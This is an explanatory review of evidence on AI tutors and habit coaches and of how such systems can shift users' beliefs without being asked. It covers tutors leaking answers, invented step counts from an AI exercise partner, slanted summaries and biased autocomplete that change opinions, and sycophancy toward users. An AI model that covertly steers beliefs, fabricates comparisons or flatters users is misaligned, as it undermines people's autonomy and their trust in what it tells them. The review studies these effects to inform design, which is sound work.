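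*EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise moves decisions out of a single prompt. Its programming tutor classifies the student's request, retrieves approved course material and then chooses whether to explain, hint, help locate a bug, correct a misconception or refuse and suggest a next step. The main model drafts a reply, and a separate model checks each claim in it against the course material. If more than a fifth of the claims lack support, or the draft gives away a forbidden solution, the system writes a new draft. On 600 test queries, the tutor still gave away answers in 9.8 percent of the cases where it should not have, the lowest rate among the systems compared.

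### What later trials found

More recent trials have mostly found that AI tutors improve unaided performance. In *StudentBench*, published by Handshake AI in September 2026, each of the 2,383 participants took a 27-question test on the quantitative or verbal part of the GRE and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent one hour with an AI tutor by text chat, with an expert human tutor by video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterwards they took a second test of the same length and difficulty. The study included 13 AI tutors for each part of the exam, some based on small, cheap models.

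After adjustment for starting scores, people with an AI tutor improved 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, with a 95 percent interval from 4.08 to 8.21. That is between one and a half and two more correct answers. People with a human tutor improved 7.04 points more than those who watched videos.

In a direct comparison, the AI tutors were 0.58 points behind the human tutors, with a 90 percent interval from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead. The researchers had defined the two as equivalent if this whole interval lay within 4.09 points of zero, and it did. But 4.09 points is about two thirds of the benefit of AI tutoring, so the interval is more informative than the word "equivalent". The two were also equivalent by this definition on the quantitative part alone, but not on the verbal part, where the AI tutors may have been as much as 4.3 points worse.

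*StudentBench* measured learning only right after the session. It also had no group that spent the hour practising GRE questions alone, so some of the 6.15 points may come from practice rather than from the tutor. The lack of such a group is a serious gap, because in the Turkish trial practising alone worked as well as practising with hints.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) made a more demanding comparison. For four weeks, English pupils aged roughly 13 to 15 spent about half an hour a week revising science with either the AI tutor Medly or any other materials they liked. Medly's users scored 0.33 SD higher on the final test (interval 0.18 to 0.48). However, only 644 of the 929 pupils who started took the test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. If the pupils who dropped out differed between the groups,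 the estimate could be too high or too low.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (November 2026) reports the longest trial, which covered 7,200 students over three semesters in 55 classes on applied subjects such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers then randomly chose which classes would use them at once and which would wait a term. They compared how exam results in the two groups changed from earlier years. This removes the effect of lasting differences between classes, such as one instructor setting harder exams than another.

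The AI tools raised scores by 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59) when each student was weighted equally, and by 0.26 SD (interval 0.02 to 0.51) when each class was. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to large. The students sat supervised exams, usually on paper, so the gain reflects what they could do without AI.

It is less clear which tools helped, because the trial was too small to compare designs. Instructors built 33 types, including tutors for targeted practice, coaches that answered with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before receiving an answer. Instructors could not always make the tools behave as designed, however. One rewrote a prompt several times, but the tool still gave away answers to discussion questions.

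There is good evidence against handing over solutions but much less for any particular combination of hints and questions, and *StudentBench* gives another reason for caution about the individual steps of guided tutoring. Its tutors worked from short prompts that told them to teach the method and not hand over answers. The study also tested longer prompts that called for an attempt before any hint and for explanations from the student. Students gained less with the longer prompts in an early pilot and more in later groups, but neither difference was statistically reliable, and the later groups studied at different times. The models' tutoring habits also varied greatly. Claude Opus 5 checked students' reasoning repeatedly in 69 percent of its sessions and GPT-5.5 Pro in only 7 percent, yet the study detected no difference in learning among the 12 tutors it compared across both parts of the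 exam.

### When students leave a restrictive tutor

A tutor that withholds answers competes with general chatbots that supply them. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) studied this issue with 132 students on an introductory programming course. Each student completed three tasks with one of four versions of a GPT-4o assistant. Two versions responded only with questions, and two gave brief explanations without complete solutions. Within each pair, one version had access to the programming problem and the student's code, while the other had access only to the chat.

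Students rated the questioning tutor that could see their code lowest for helping them complete the tasks, at 3.53 out of 5, while the other versions scored between 4.12 and 4.27. After the tasks, 48 percent of its users could fully explain a bug they had fixed, compared with 67 percent of those who had received direct explanations from an assistant that saw their code. This difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that questioning harmed learning. But it also does not support the idea that students disliked the tutor because it made them learn more.

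Seven of the 30 students with the lowest-rated version (23 percent) said they had also used another chatbot, compared with 9 to 15 percent for the other versions. Chance could easily explain the gap. Students who used another chatbot mostly complained of inadequate guidance, and some said the assistant kept going in circles. The true rate of using other chatbots may be higher, because the researchers excluded anyone who had not used the assigned assistant at all, and some of those students may have gone straight to ChatGPT.

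A student who leaves the tutor can get the whole solution from a general chatbot, which brings back the danger seen with GPT Base. The operator also loses the transcript, so it can't notice whether the student is struggling or whether the conversation is influencing their other beliefs. A tutor that is slightly less strict but keeps its users may therefore teach more. Eastwood and colleagues suggest moving between questions and direct guidance as the student progresses or becomes confused, which fits the evidence from the chemistry tutor. Designers should still include some questioning. Eastwood and colleagues also cite work by Tran and colleagues in which slower, question-based tutoring produced larger learning gains, especially for students who knew less at the start.

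Operators should not choose a design by its ratings alone. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), students learning to test software rated general AI as more helpful than TestCompass, a tutor that gave recommendations but left them to write the tests. Yet students using general AI did not write tests that covered significantly more of the required behaviour. In the 19-university trial, exam results improved with no detectable change in course ratings or engagement, so an operator looking only at ratings would have missed the improvement.

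### Misjudging one's own skill

Tutoring can also change what students believe about their own ability. Students with GPT Tutor earned practice grades more than twice as high as those of students without AI, but did no better on the test. A student who judged their readiness by those practice grades would have badly overestimated it. Students can also overestimate their ability after following a clear explanation, because understanding each line is easier than producing it.

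A student's estimate of their own competence is a supporting belief, since they use it to decide what to study next and when to stop. A good tutor should make the estimate more accurate, whether that means raising or lowering it.

The trials do not show that AI generally makes students overconfident. Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. The control group's average rose from 1.56 to 4.79 during the study session. Access to AI improved test scores but made almost no difference to this rise. After the second test a week later, both groups thought they had answered about 37 or 38 percent of the questions correctly. The true average was 51.2 percent, so these students underestimated themselves with or without AI.

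In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), the students without AI support were the overconfident ones. They rated their understanding of the first task at 4.65 out of 5, but their average grade was 1.90 out of 3, the lowest in the study. The other students used AI in one of three ways: writing explanations for their future selves, taking quizzes that contrasted similar ideas, or receiving guided hints. One of these groups rated its understanding lowest, at 4.32, yet averaged 2.36 on the test. Harder study methods may make people more aware of what they don't know, although the ratings differed only slightly.

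Two smaller results add little certainty. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* found no consistent rise in students' confidence or self-rated knowledge with either general AI or TestCompass. Hossain and colleagues found that students' confidence matched their accuracy more closely after using EduGuard than after a tutor based on GPT-4o mini, but only ten students took part.

A designer can address the problem by having the tutor regularly set questions for students to answer without help, and ask them to predict whether they will get them right. A student who expects eight correct answers out of ten and gets four learns that they overestimated their skill, which they would not have seen from a page of correct answers produced with help. None of these trials tested that feature on its own, so an operator should check that it improves students' estimates and doesn't just discourage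 them.

*StudentBench* prompted models to describe weaknesses as areas for growth and avoid words such as "careless" or "shaky". Kind language may keep a nervous student working, but a student who hears only about growth may not realise that they are likely to fail. A tutor can gently tell a student that they have missed four of the last five questions on ratios. The chemistry tutor's rule against praising wrong answers addresses a similar problem, since a sycophantic model might otherwise treat a mistake as progress.

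The same *StudentBench* prompts gave the model the goal of raising the student's score on the second test, but instructed it to talk to students about learning and achieving their best GRE score. These aims largely coincide, so the instruction probably did little harm. Still, the tutor could have told students its actual goal, and operators writing similar prompts should allow this.

### Which side beliefs the trials measured

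A few of these studies measured beliefs about AI. The control group in Contractor and Reyes's trial expected AI to add 25.5 percentage points to their scores on the second test, more than six times the estimated effect of 3.9. Students who had been free to use AI estimated the gain at 3.0 points. Because students were randomly assigned, access to the tool probably caused much of this difference and gave them a more realistic view of AI. But the groups answered slightly different questions, because the control group had to imagine working with AI and the other group had to imagine working without it.

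Eastwood and colleagues asked whether the assistant provided correct information, and found no significant difference among the four versions. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) studied an AI tutor on a cybersecurity course, and 40.6 percent of the 293 students surveyed agreed that they could trust its information. The survey had no control group, so it cannot show whether using the tutor raised or lowered their trust. A low figure also doesn't necessarily mean that the students were too suspicious, since that depends on how often the tutor was wrong.

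None of these trials reports whether tutoring changed students' political opinions or their views of themselves outside their studies. Many of the lessons covered subjects such as algebra, chemistry and programming, which give a tutor few chances to influence a student's politics. Contractor and Reyes came closer to political topics, because some of their students spent the session reading and writing about carbon capture or gene editing. They tested what those students had learned about the technology, but did not ask whether the students had become more or less willing to see governments fund or restrict it.

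## Designing a coach that helps users change habits

To help a user change a habit, a coach often has to work on supporting beliefs about the user's own ability, the benefits of changing and what counts as normal. Each of these beliefs is harder to check than a line of algebra. A student can also learn to expand brackets without changing their opinion of themselves.

Confidence can make success more likely, because people who expect to succeed may keep trying for longer. This gives a coach a reason to exaggerate a user's chances, and the user discovers the exaggeration only by failing. A coach can check the expected benefits of a habit against medical research, but research describes averages, so a coach that promises one user better sleep by Friday is guessing. Beliefs about what is normal depend on the comparison group. A man may drink more than most adults in his country but less than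 most of his friends, so the coach's choice of group can leave him ashamed or reassured.

Coaching also has no final exam to show whether it worked. The coach often relies on what users report about themselves, and how much someone ought to drink or weigh is partly a question of values. A coach can also reach the goal by bad means, such as shaming a user into skipping dinner. The user then logs fewer calories, and the operator sees progress.

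### What the main techniques do to beliefs

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes motivational interviewing as a counselling method that draws motivation out of the client instead of imposing advice. The coach asks why the user might want to change, restates the answer to check it, and asks permission before offering information. Hearing their own reasons can make the change seem more important to users. The method becomes pressure if the coach repeats only the reasons for changing. If a user says that wine helps them unwind but ruins their sleep, a coach that restates only the effect on sleep is using the user's words to steer them.

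Language models can imitate this style well. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies. In one, independent coders judged about 93 percent of a GPT-4 coach's behaviour consistent with the method or neutral. It is less clear that adapting the style to each user adds much. In another, Hoang and colleagues had 140 adults talk with either a coach that adapted to their motivation or a baseline version. Users' readiness to change rose with both, and the researchers detected no difference between them. Readiness rose more among users who agreed on a plan, but they may have been keener to begin with.

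An if-then plan ties an action to a situation in advance, for example "If I get home before seven, I'll walk round the block before I sit down." It works less through beliefs than the other techniques do, since its main purpose is to spare users a decision when they're tired. Users' confidence may still rise or fall depending on whether they keep the plan. The coach puts pressure on users if it writes the plan for them and then treats a missed walk as a broken promise.

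Self-monitoring mostly corrects target beliefs. A person who writes down every drink may find that the weekly total is well above their guess. But monitoring can also become surveillance. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) describes a diet trial in which software checked each food diary in the morning, asked for missing entries in the afternoon and prompted inactive users in the evening. The researchers needed complete data, but an everyday coach that did the same could make users feel guilty about a forgotten entry, and they might start inventing meals to fill the gaps.

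Feedback compares the user's record with a goal, with their past behaviour or with other people. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026), some students had an AI exercise partner called Alex, which appeared to walk alongside them. Every hour, GPT-4o made up a step count for Alex, using the student's own recent counts and an instruction to create an "optimal challenge". The students knew that Alex was an AI, and the app displayed its progress towards the daily goal, but the steps were fictional and chosen for their effect on the student. A coach could instead say openly, "Here is a slightly harder target for this afternoon." If that works less well than an invented partner, it is because users react to the partner's effort as if it were real.

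Reminders change few beliefs by themselves, and leaving them out can make users less likely to follow a programme. In *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot*, a two-week study of a sleep chatbot, only 44 of 107 participants followed the programme, partly because many waited for the chatbot to write first. The wording of reminders also matters. One user of the exercise app Bloom appreciated that its coach asked how a session had gone instead of whether it had happened, while other users found the messages repetitive.

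Most existing coaches give instructions and information more than they ask questions. In *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 38 language-model systems for conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. They found that 79 percent told users how to perform a behaviour and 71 percent gave information about health consequences, while half used feedback and monitoring. Reminders usually followed fixed rules or templates, so an operator can check the wording before users receive it. Only 13 of the 38 studies fully reported the prompts or system messages, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a designer instructed the model to pressure users.

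### Trials of language-model coaches

The strongest randomised evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from two trials on exercise and one on diet.

| Trial | Comparison | Duration | Dropout | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jörke and colleagues: exercise, 54 adults | Similar app without a language model | 4 weeks | 2 of 56 | Both groups became more active, with no detectable difference between them |
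| Silacci and colleagues: exercise, 280 students | Human partner, or no partner | 3 months, plus 3 months of follow-up | 54 percent | No detectable gain in steps over exercising alone |
| Li and colleagues: diet, 81 people | Scripted chatbot | 7 weeks | 6 of 87 | No consistent gain in keeping to dietary goals |

Bloom combines a language-model coach with weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grows as the user completes activities. The control group had the plans, the garden and reminders written from templates, but no coach. Across both groups, participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, and the share who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 36 to 72 percent. The control group's daily steps rose by 692 more than the Bloom group's, while activity in the Bloom group held up slightly better from week to week,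 but chance could explain both differences. Without a control group, an operator might have credited the coach with the whole improvement.

The coach's users seemed to change their beliefs more than the control group did. On a five-point scale, their belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 in the control group. Their satisfaction with how active they were rose by 1.4 points, compared with 1.0. Confidence in being able to exercise regularly did not change in either group. Jörke and colleagues ran no significance tests on these answers because they had asked so many questions, so the differences are only suggestive.

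Jörke and colleagues think such shifts in outlook may help people stay active in the long run. But the coach's users became more satisfied with their activity without becoming detectably more active than the control group. A coach could raise satisfaction by correcting a mistake, as when one user realised that digging in the garden counted as exercise, or by making people content with too little activity. An evaluator could distinguish the two by comparing each person's belief about how active they are with their watch data.

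Silacci and colleagues set every student the same goal of 10,000 steps a day. Students with a human partner walked more than those whose AI partner looked like a cyborg, but no other comparison was statistically significant. With its sample size, the study had only a 62 percent chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The high dropout rate makes the results even less certain.

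Students with an AI partner nevertheless reported a stronger working bond than those with a human partner. The questionnaire measured this bond with statements such as "I feel that Alex appreciates me." People can walk more without believing that software appreciates them, so this is a side belief. The trial suggests that an AI partner can encourage this belief without any measurable gain in exercise.

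Li and colleagues compared a scripted chatbot that commented on users' food diaries with two versions that added a language model. In one, the model reworded the chatbot's messages. The other also offered counselling from a model trained on people's struggles with food. In a separate test before the trial, people preferred the reworded messages about 65 percent of the time. In the trial, users of the version with counselling moved 3.3 percentage points closer to their calorie goals, compared with 0.6 points for users of the scripted version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only one of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients was significant, about what chance alone would produce. The language model also had little or no effect on mood or engagement.

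The trial ran in 2024 on Llama 3 8B, a small and now very old model, and the two exercise trials also used outdated models. A better model might coach better, but operators should not infer this from how much people like its messages. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* reports that 68 percent of 632 participants preferred a model's messages to those of human experts when the messages suited their readiness to change. Stanford University (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial of that coach, in which each person tries more than one version in turn. Such a trial can test whether the messages people prefer also get them to move more.

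The three teams in the table measured supporting beliefs, mood and feelings about the partner, which is more than most trials of tutors measured. None of the teams lists political opinions or general trust in AI among its outcomes, so their results don't show whether weeks of coaching change what people think about anything else.

Evidence on smoking, sleep and alcohol is thinner. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) tested feasibility with 23 smokers over four weeks. Users of the sleep chatbot slept better after two weeks, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to use it. *Reducing alcohol consumption in UK armed forces veterans* (Leightley, Williamson and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-personalised messages with generic ones over 12 weeks, again mainly to test feasibility. Only about a quarter of the 2,871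 people who registered for the app used it enough to meet the study's criteria. According to DecenTrialz's *Pilot Study of an AI Chatbot for Reducing Alcohol Use in Adults*, a randomised pilot in Hong Kong was still recruiting its 50 participants in March 2026.

### Results from older systems

Chatbots and apps that predate current language models have been studied for longer. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* reports a 2022 trial of a chatbot for quitting smoking, in which 26 percent of users and 18.8 percent of the control group were abstinent after six months, although many participants dropped out. EMJ's *AI Program Matches Human Coaching in Diabetes Prevention* covers a trial with 368 adults in which an AI-led programme did about as well as human coaches over a year. That trial began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's conversational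 coaches.

People in alcohol studies can improve greatly without the tool being tested. In *Efficacy and safety of a digital therapeutic for alcohol dependence*, users of a therapeutic app had 12.2 fewer heavy drinking days per four weeks by week 12, but the app accounted for only 2.8 of those days because the control group, which received enhanced standard treatment, also improved greatly. *A Narrative Review of Alcohol Prevention Interventions Among Older Adults* describes a comparison of a Facebook chatbot with a self-guided app. Both groups cut down by about one drink per drinking day, but there was no untreated group, so it is impossible to tell how much either tool contributed.

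*Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* (Potel and Kumashiro, 2026) reviews purpose-built coaching chatbots and concludes that they can support short-term motivation and some changes in behaviour, but that their lasting effects are inconsistent. Scripted chatbots often frustrated users when they misunderstood unexpected replies, but their designers could read every message in advance. A language model writes new messages for each user, so it may not have the same benefits or be as safe as a scripted coach.

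### Checking the coach's picture of the user

A coach adapts its advice to its understanding of the user's goals, values and circumstances, which may be wrong. If a father keeps missing the gym because he has chosen to look after his son, the coach may infer that he lacks discipline and try to strengthen his willpower. He would defend his choice if the coach asked about it.

*Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, proposes that the coach hold an alignment dialogue when a user does not follow a plan, asking what got in the way and what mattered more to them at the time. Chen's prototype stores facts from the answers as a network of linked statements, for example that childcare conflicts with evening exercise. The software compares this network with a second one that holds medical and behavioural knowledge. It can then suggest something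 both healthy and feasible, such as a walk with friends instead of a gym visit. The software updates the user's network as the conversation continues, so later advice need not follow an old preference.

In a focus group, Chen found that questions about deeper matters such as values often made participants feel judged or guilty. Participants also found explicit mentions of their values passive-aggressive or annoying. A coach could easily come across this way by responding to a missed run with "You said that health was important to you."

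A larger experiment compared ways of asking people why they had not followed a plan. Open questions made people feel they had explained themselves more completely, but took more effort and made the conversation less pleasant. Multiple-choice questions were easier but could limit the depth and variety of the answers. A designer might therefore offer a few common reasons alongside a space for the user's own words, ask about circumstances before values, and let the user correct the coach's summary. Chen's studies examined the conversations and the information they produced, and nobody has yet shown that such dialogues improve habits.

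The counselling feature in Li and colleagues' trial had a simple version of this check. When a user described a struggle, the chatbot restated it and asked whether it had understood. If the user said no, it tried again, up to a limit. It offered comfort and a more positive way to see the problem only after getting it right, and it asked permission before suggesting what to do. This procedure did not clearly improve users' diets, but it is still a fairer way to influence someone than acting on a guess about them.

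### A user who wants to drink less

A woman who drinks wine most evenings and several pints on Fridays tells a coach that she wants to cut down because she sleeps badly and snaps at her children on Saturday mornings. The coach should first ask whether she has had shaking, sweating or seizures when she went without alcohol, because sudden withdrawal can be dangerous for people who are dependent. If she has, she needs medical advice before starting any plan. In this example, she reports none of these symptoms.

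The coach could give her accurate information about risk, such as that alcohol can help people fall asleep but disturbs their sleep later in the night, and that regular drinking raises the risk of several cancers, with heavier drinking raising it more. These are target beliefs if she has asked about the effects of drinking. The coach should say how large a risk is, as a number of people out of a hundred or a thousand where good figures exist, because "double the risk" sounds alarming even when the original risk is tiny.

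The coach might get a quicker reaction by frightening her with exaggerated claims, such as that her liver is probably already failing or that her children will remember her as a drunk. It has no evidence for either claim, and the second also attacks her view of herself as a mother, which she never asked the coach to change. She might drink less that week, but she might also stop logging her drinks honestly, and then the coach couldn't help her or notice that it was failing.

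In the remaining option, the coach starts with her own reasons. It asks what she enjoys about the wine and what downsides she sees, and learns that the wine marks the end of her working day. Together they write a plan: "If I've finished work and it's a weekday, I'll make a pot of tea and sit in the garden for ten minutes." She agrees to log her drinks and how she slept so she can check for herself whether drinking less helps. The coach asks whether she would like a reminder and, if so, when.

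The coach should give her accurate information along with this plan. Her own reasons may rest on a mistake, such as thinking that Friday's pints are harmless because she drinks nothing on Sundays. A coach that built only on her existing beliefs would leave that mistake in place. The coach can ask, "Would you like to know how drinking that much in one evening affects the body?" and accept a no, unless she is in immediate danger.

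Two weeks later, her log shows wine on two weekday evenings instead of five, but no change on Fridays. The coach should tell her both results. If she sleeps no better, it should also admit that she hasn't had the benefit she hoped for, and ask whether she wants to continue, change the plan or see a doctor about her sleep.

### When the goal changes

Now suppose she decides to keep her Friday pints. She has thought about it, knows the risks, and values the evening with her friends more than cutting down further. The coach should check that it has understood her, mention any important risk she hasn't considered, and then record the new goal. If it kept pressing her to give up the Friday pints, it would be pursuing a goal she no longer has.

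If a user messages the coach from the pub at eleven at night to say "forget the whole thing", she may have changed her mind, or she may regret the message by morning. She and the coach can agree beforehand how to handle such messages. The coach might remind her of the plan once, leave the choice to her, and ask the next day whether her goal has changed. It should not treat her calmer self as always right, because people also set goals in a burst of guilt and later have good reasons to abandon them. But the coach should not help with a new goal that is dangerous in itself, such as a starvation diet.

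A coach's gentle manner can protect one user from overreaching and lower another's ambitions. According to Stanford University (2026), health coaches interviewed by Bloom's lead designer, Matthew Jörke, preferred facilitating to prescribing, especially with beginners. One Bloom user was glad that the coach had talked her out of adding strength training too soon. Another complained that it "was talking me out of doing the work", and a third complained that it accepted whatever he proposed.

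Bloom's users completed 87 percent of the exercise they had planned, compared with 83 percent in the control group, but they also edited their plans more often. A coach can raise its completion rate by making plans easier, so an evaluator should keep the original goal and every revision, and note who proposed each change and what reason the user gave. The evaluator should report progress against both the original and the latest goal.

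Operators may also begin with a goal that the user has not adopted. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025) describes a chatbot meant to bring smokers closer to deciding to quit. Many smokers would welcome that conversation, but those who are undecided have not yet made quitting their stated goal. The chatbot should disclose its aim at the start and let the smoker choose whether to discuss quitting. If the smoker then explains why they intend to keep smoking, the chatbot can correct factual mistakes and offer help for later, but it should not keep raising the question until they change their answer.

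## Finding where unrequested belief change enters a helpful conversation

A chatbot that keeps asking a smoker to reconsider is easy to catch because its messages make its aim plain. Influence can be harder to notice when it is part of the help itself. It can come from the facts a tutor selects, the sentences it offers to finish, the tone of its answers, or an operator's instruction that the user never reads.

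Researchers have tested each of these routes, but not with tutors or coaches. Participants in these studies read summaries, wrote short essays, judged claims or chose between products. The results show designers where to look and roughly how large an effect can get, but designers still have to measure the effect in their own products.

### True facts, selected and framed

Suppose every sentence in a lesson on the Seattle strike is true, but the lesson explains the workers' grievances before it describes the disruption. If someone then asks readers whether strikes are justified, those grievances are likely to come to mind first.

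Shu and colleagues tested this with 1,912 American adults. Everyone read about the Seattle strike and the protests of the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of students who campaigned from 1968 for universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of color. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions of the two texts, one from Wikipedia and three from GPT-4o.

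For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher, which is close to what the operator of a history tutor might write. For the other two, they gave it a set of liberal or conservative answers to survey questions so that it wrote from that point of view. All the summaries were factually accurate. After each text, participants answered questions about related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should promote social justice. The researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

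| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative frame | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal frame | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |

The default summaries moved readers' opinions in the same direction as the deliberately liberal ones, but half as far. The deliberately conservative summaries moved opinions about as far as the default ones did, in the opposite direction. The default summaries' effect was small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale.

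The effect of the default summaries is also less certain than that of the liberal frame. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. Smaller groups give less precise estimates, so these comparisons could have missed a small effect. But a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence for no effect against the evidence for one, moderately favoured no effect in each group. The liberal frame had a significant effect in all three groups, while the conservative frame had one only among conservatives. The researchers suggest that an instruction to write conservatively may have worked against the model's own leaning.

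In further checks, GPT-4o's default framing of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also tended to be liberal, even without the instruction to act as a historian. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one may lean less, more or in the other direction. Operators therefore can't assume that their own students will shift by 0.14 SD, but the experiment gives them a reason to test their tutors.

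The same kind of text also helped people learn. Karell and colleagues report results for the same two events, four versions and number of participants, so the two papers appear to describe one experiment. Readers of the default AI summaries scored 0.48 SD higher on factual questions than readers of Wikipedia. In an earlier experiment with 193 people, readers of an AI summary of the strike outscored readers of a blog post by University of Washington experts by the same margin. Telling people that AI had written the text made no significant difference.

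The gain in knowledge was more than three times the shift in opinion. Many students would accept that shift in order to learn more, but nobody had asked these readers. The shift may also be unnecessary, because both the liberal and the conservative summaries produced better recall than Wikipedia, so the slant doesn't seem to have helped people remember. A more plausible cause is that the AI texts had shorter sentences and were easier to read. A designer could try to keep the texts readable while correcting the slant.

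These results also mean that an operator can't detect a slant from test scores. Readers of the conservative summaries answered slightly more questions correctly than readers of the default ones, so an operator that looked only at scores might have chosen the conservative version without noticing its slant. The two papers compare groups of readers, so they don't show whether the people who learned the most were also the ones whose opinions changed.

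Framing can affect decisions outside politics too. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which language models summarized product reviews. The models changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5 percent of cases, for example from negative to positive. The researchers then picked examples with extreme changes in framing and showed 70 people either the original reviews or the summaries. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals. Because the examples were extreme, the gap would probably be narrower in ordinary use.

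When a coach reports on a user's week, it could describe the same diary as "You drank on two evenings" or "You stayed dry on five evenings". Always opening with the lapses could gradually persuade the user that they are weak, while always opening with the successes could persuade them that they have no problem.

A model's answers to a political questionnaire depend partly on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) showed this by asking six models three standard sets of questions and varying only the identity of the person asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) likewise found that ten models moved towards the position implied by a user's words. A designer checking a tutor for political slant will learn more from the lessons it gives in reply to questions worded as students would word them than from a questionnaire.

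### Help with writing

A student who asks a tutor for help with an essay may also receive opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this with 2,582 people. Participants wrote a short essay on a public issue, and some had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had instructed to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal began with "In my view", and the tool suggested finishing the sentence by saying that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

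Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another received AI suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded these participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how much each person's opinion changed.

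In both experiments, people who used the tool ended up closer to its position. In the first, they differed from those who wrote alone by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. In the second, people who wrote without the tool did not shift. Roughly three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the tool had influenced them.

These tools pushed one side on purpose, so an ordinary writing assistant may have a smaller effect. But the results show that users are unlikely to report the effect if it occurs.

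The leading explanation is that people come to believe what they have written. Psychologists have proposed at least three ways this could happen. People may feel uncomfortable holding an opinion that conflicts with their own essay, and so change it. They may infer what they think from what they wrote, much as an observer would. Or writing about one side may make its arguments easier to remember when they take the survey. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

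Part of the evidence supports the general idea. The autocomplete tool changed opinions more than the list of arguments did, so information alone cannot account for all of the change. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted no suggestions, so something besides using the AI's wording in their essays must have influenced them.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI assistant that took one side while they wrote about whether social media is good for society. They then interviewed 19 participants, replaying each person's session and asking what they had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 writing sessions.

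The suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, which is often when people are working out what to say next. Writers stopped working out their own view and started checking whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is a much easier test for an idea to pass. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Writers then added their own examples and changed the wording, which made the borrowed idea feel like theirs.

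Rejecting a suggestion did not always remove its influence. Some writers who disagreed with the assistant spent the next few sentences arguing against it, so the suggestion still determined their subject. In the larger set of sessions, the topics that the assistant suggested strongly predicted the topics in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The assistant supplied about 31 percent of the average essay but reduced writing time by only about 7.5 percent. The writers felt in control throughout because they could edit anything, but they had no say over which ideas the assistant suggested.

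Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some participants before writing, and others afterwards, that the tool was biased, but neither warning reduced the shift. Warnings have worked better against a chatbot that argues openly. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that describing a model as politically biased before it tried to correct people's misconceptions cut its persuasive effect by 23 to 28 percent. This may be because readers know an argument comes from someone else, whereas writers regard their essay as their own. The second result also presents a problem for tutors, because the people who distrusted the model kept more of their misconceptions.

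Coaches use the same mechanism on purpose when they draw out a user's own reasons through motivational interviewing. It becomes a problem when the coach supplies the reasons. If a user types "I want to stop drinking because" and the coach completes the sentence with "I'm letting my family down", the user may accept it as roughly true and leave with a new belief about themselves. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. A tutor or coach could follow the same order by asking for the user's own notes before offering any wording.

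### Detail and confidence

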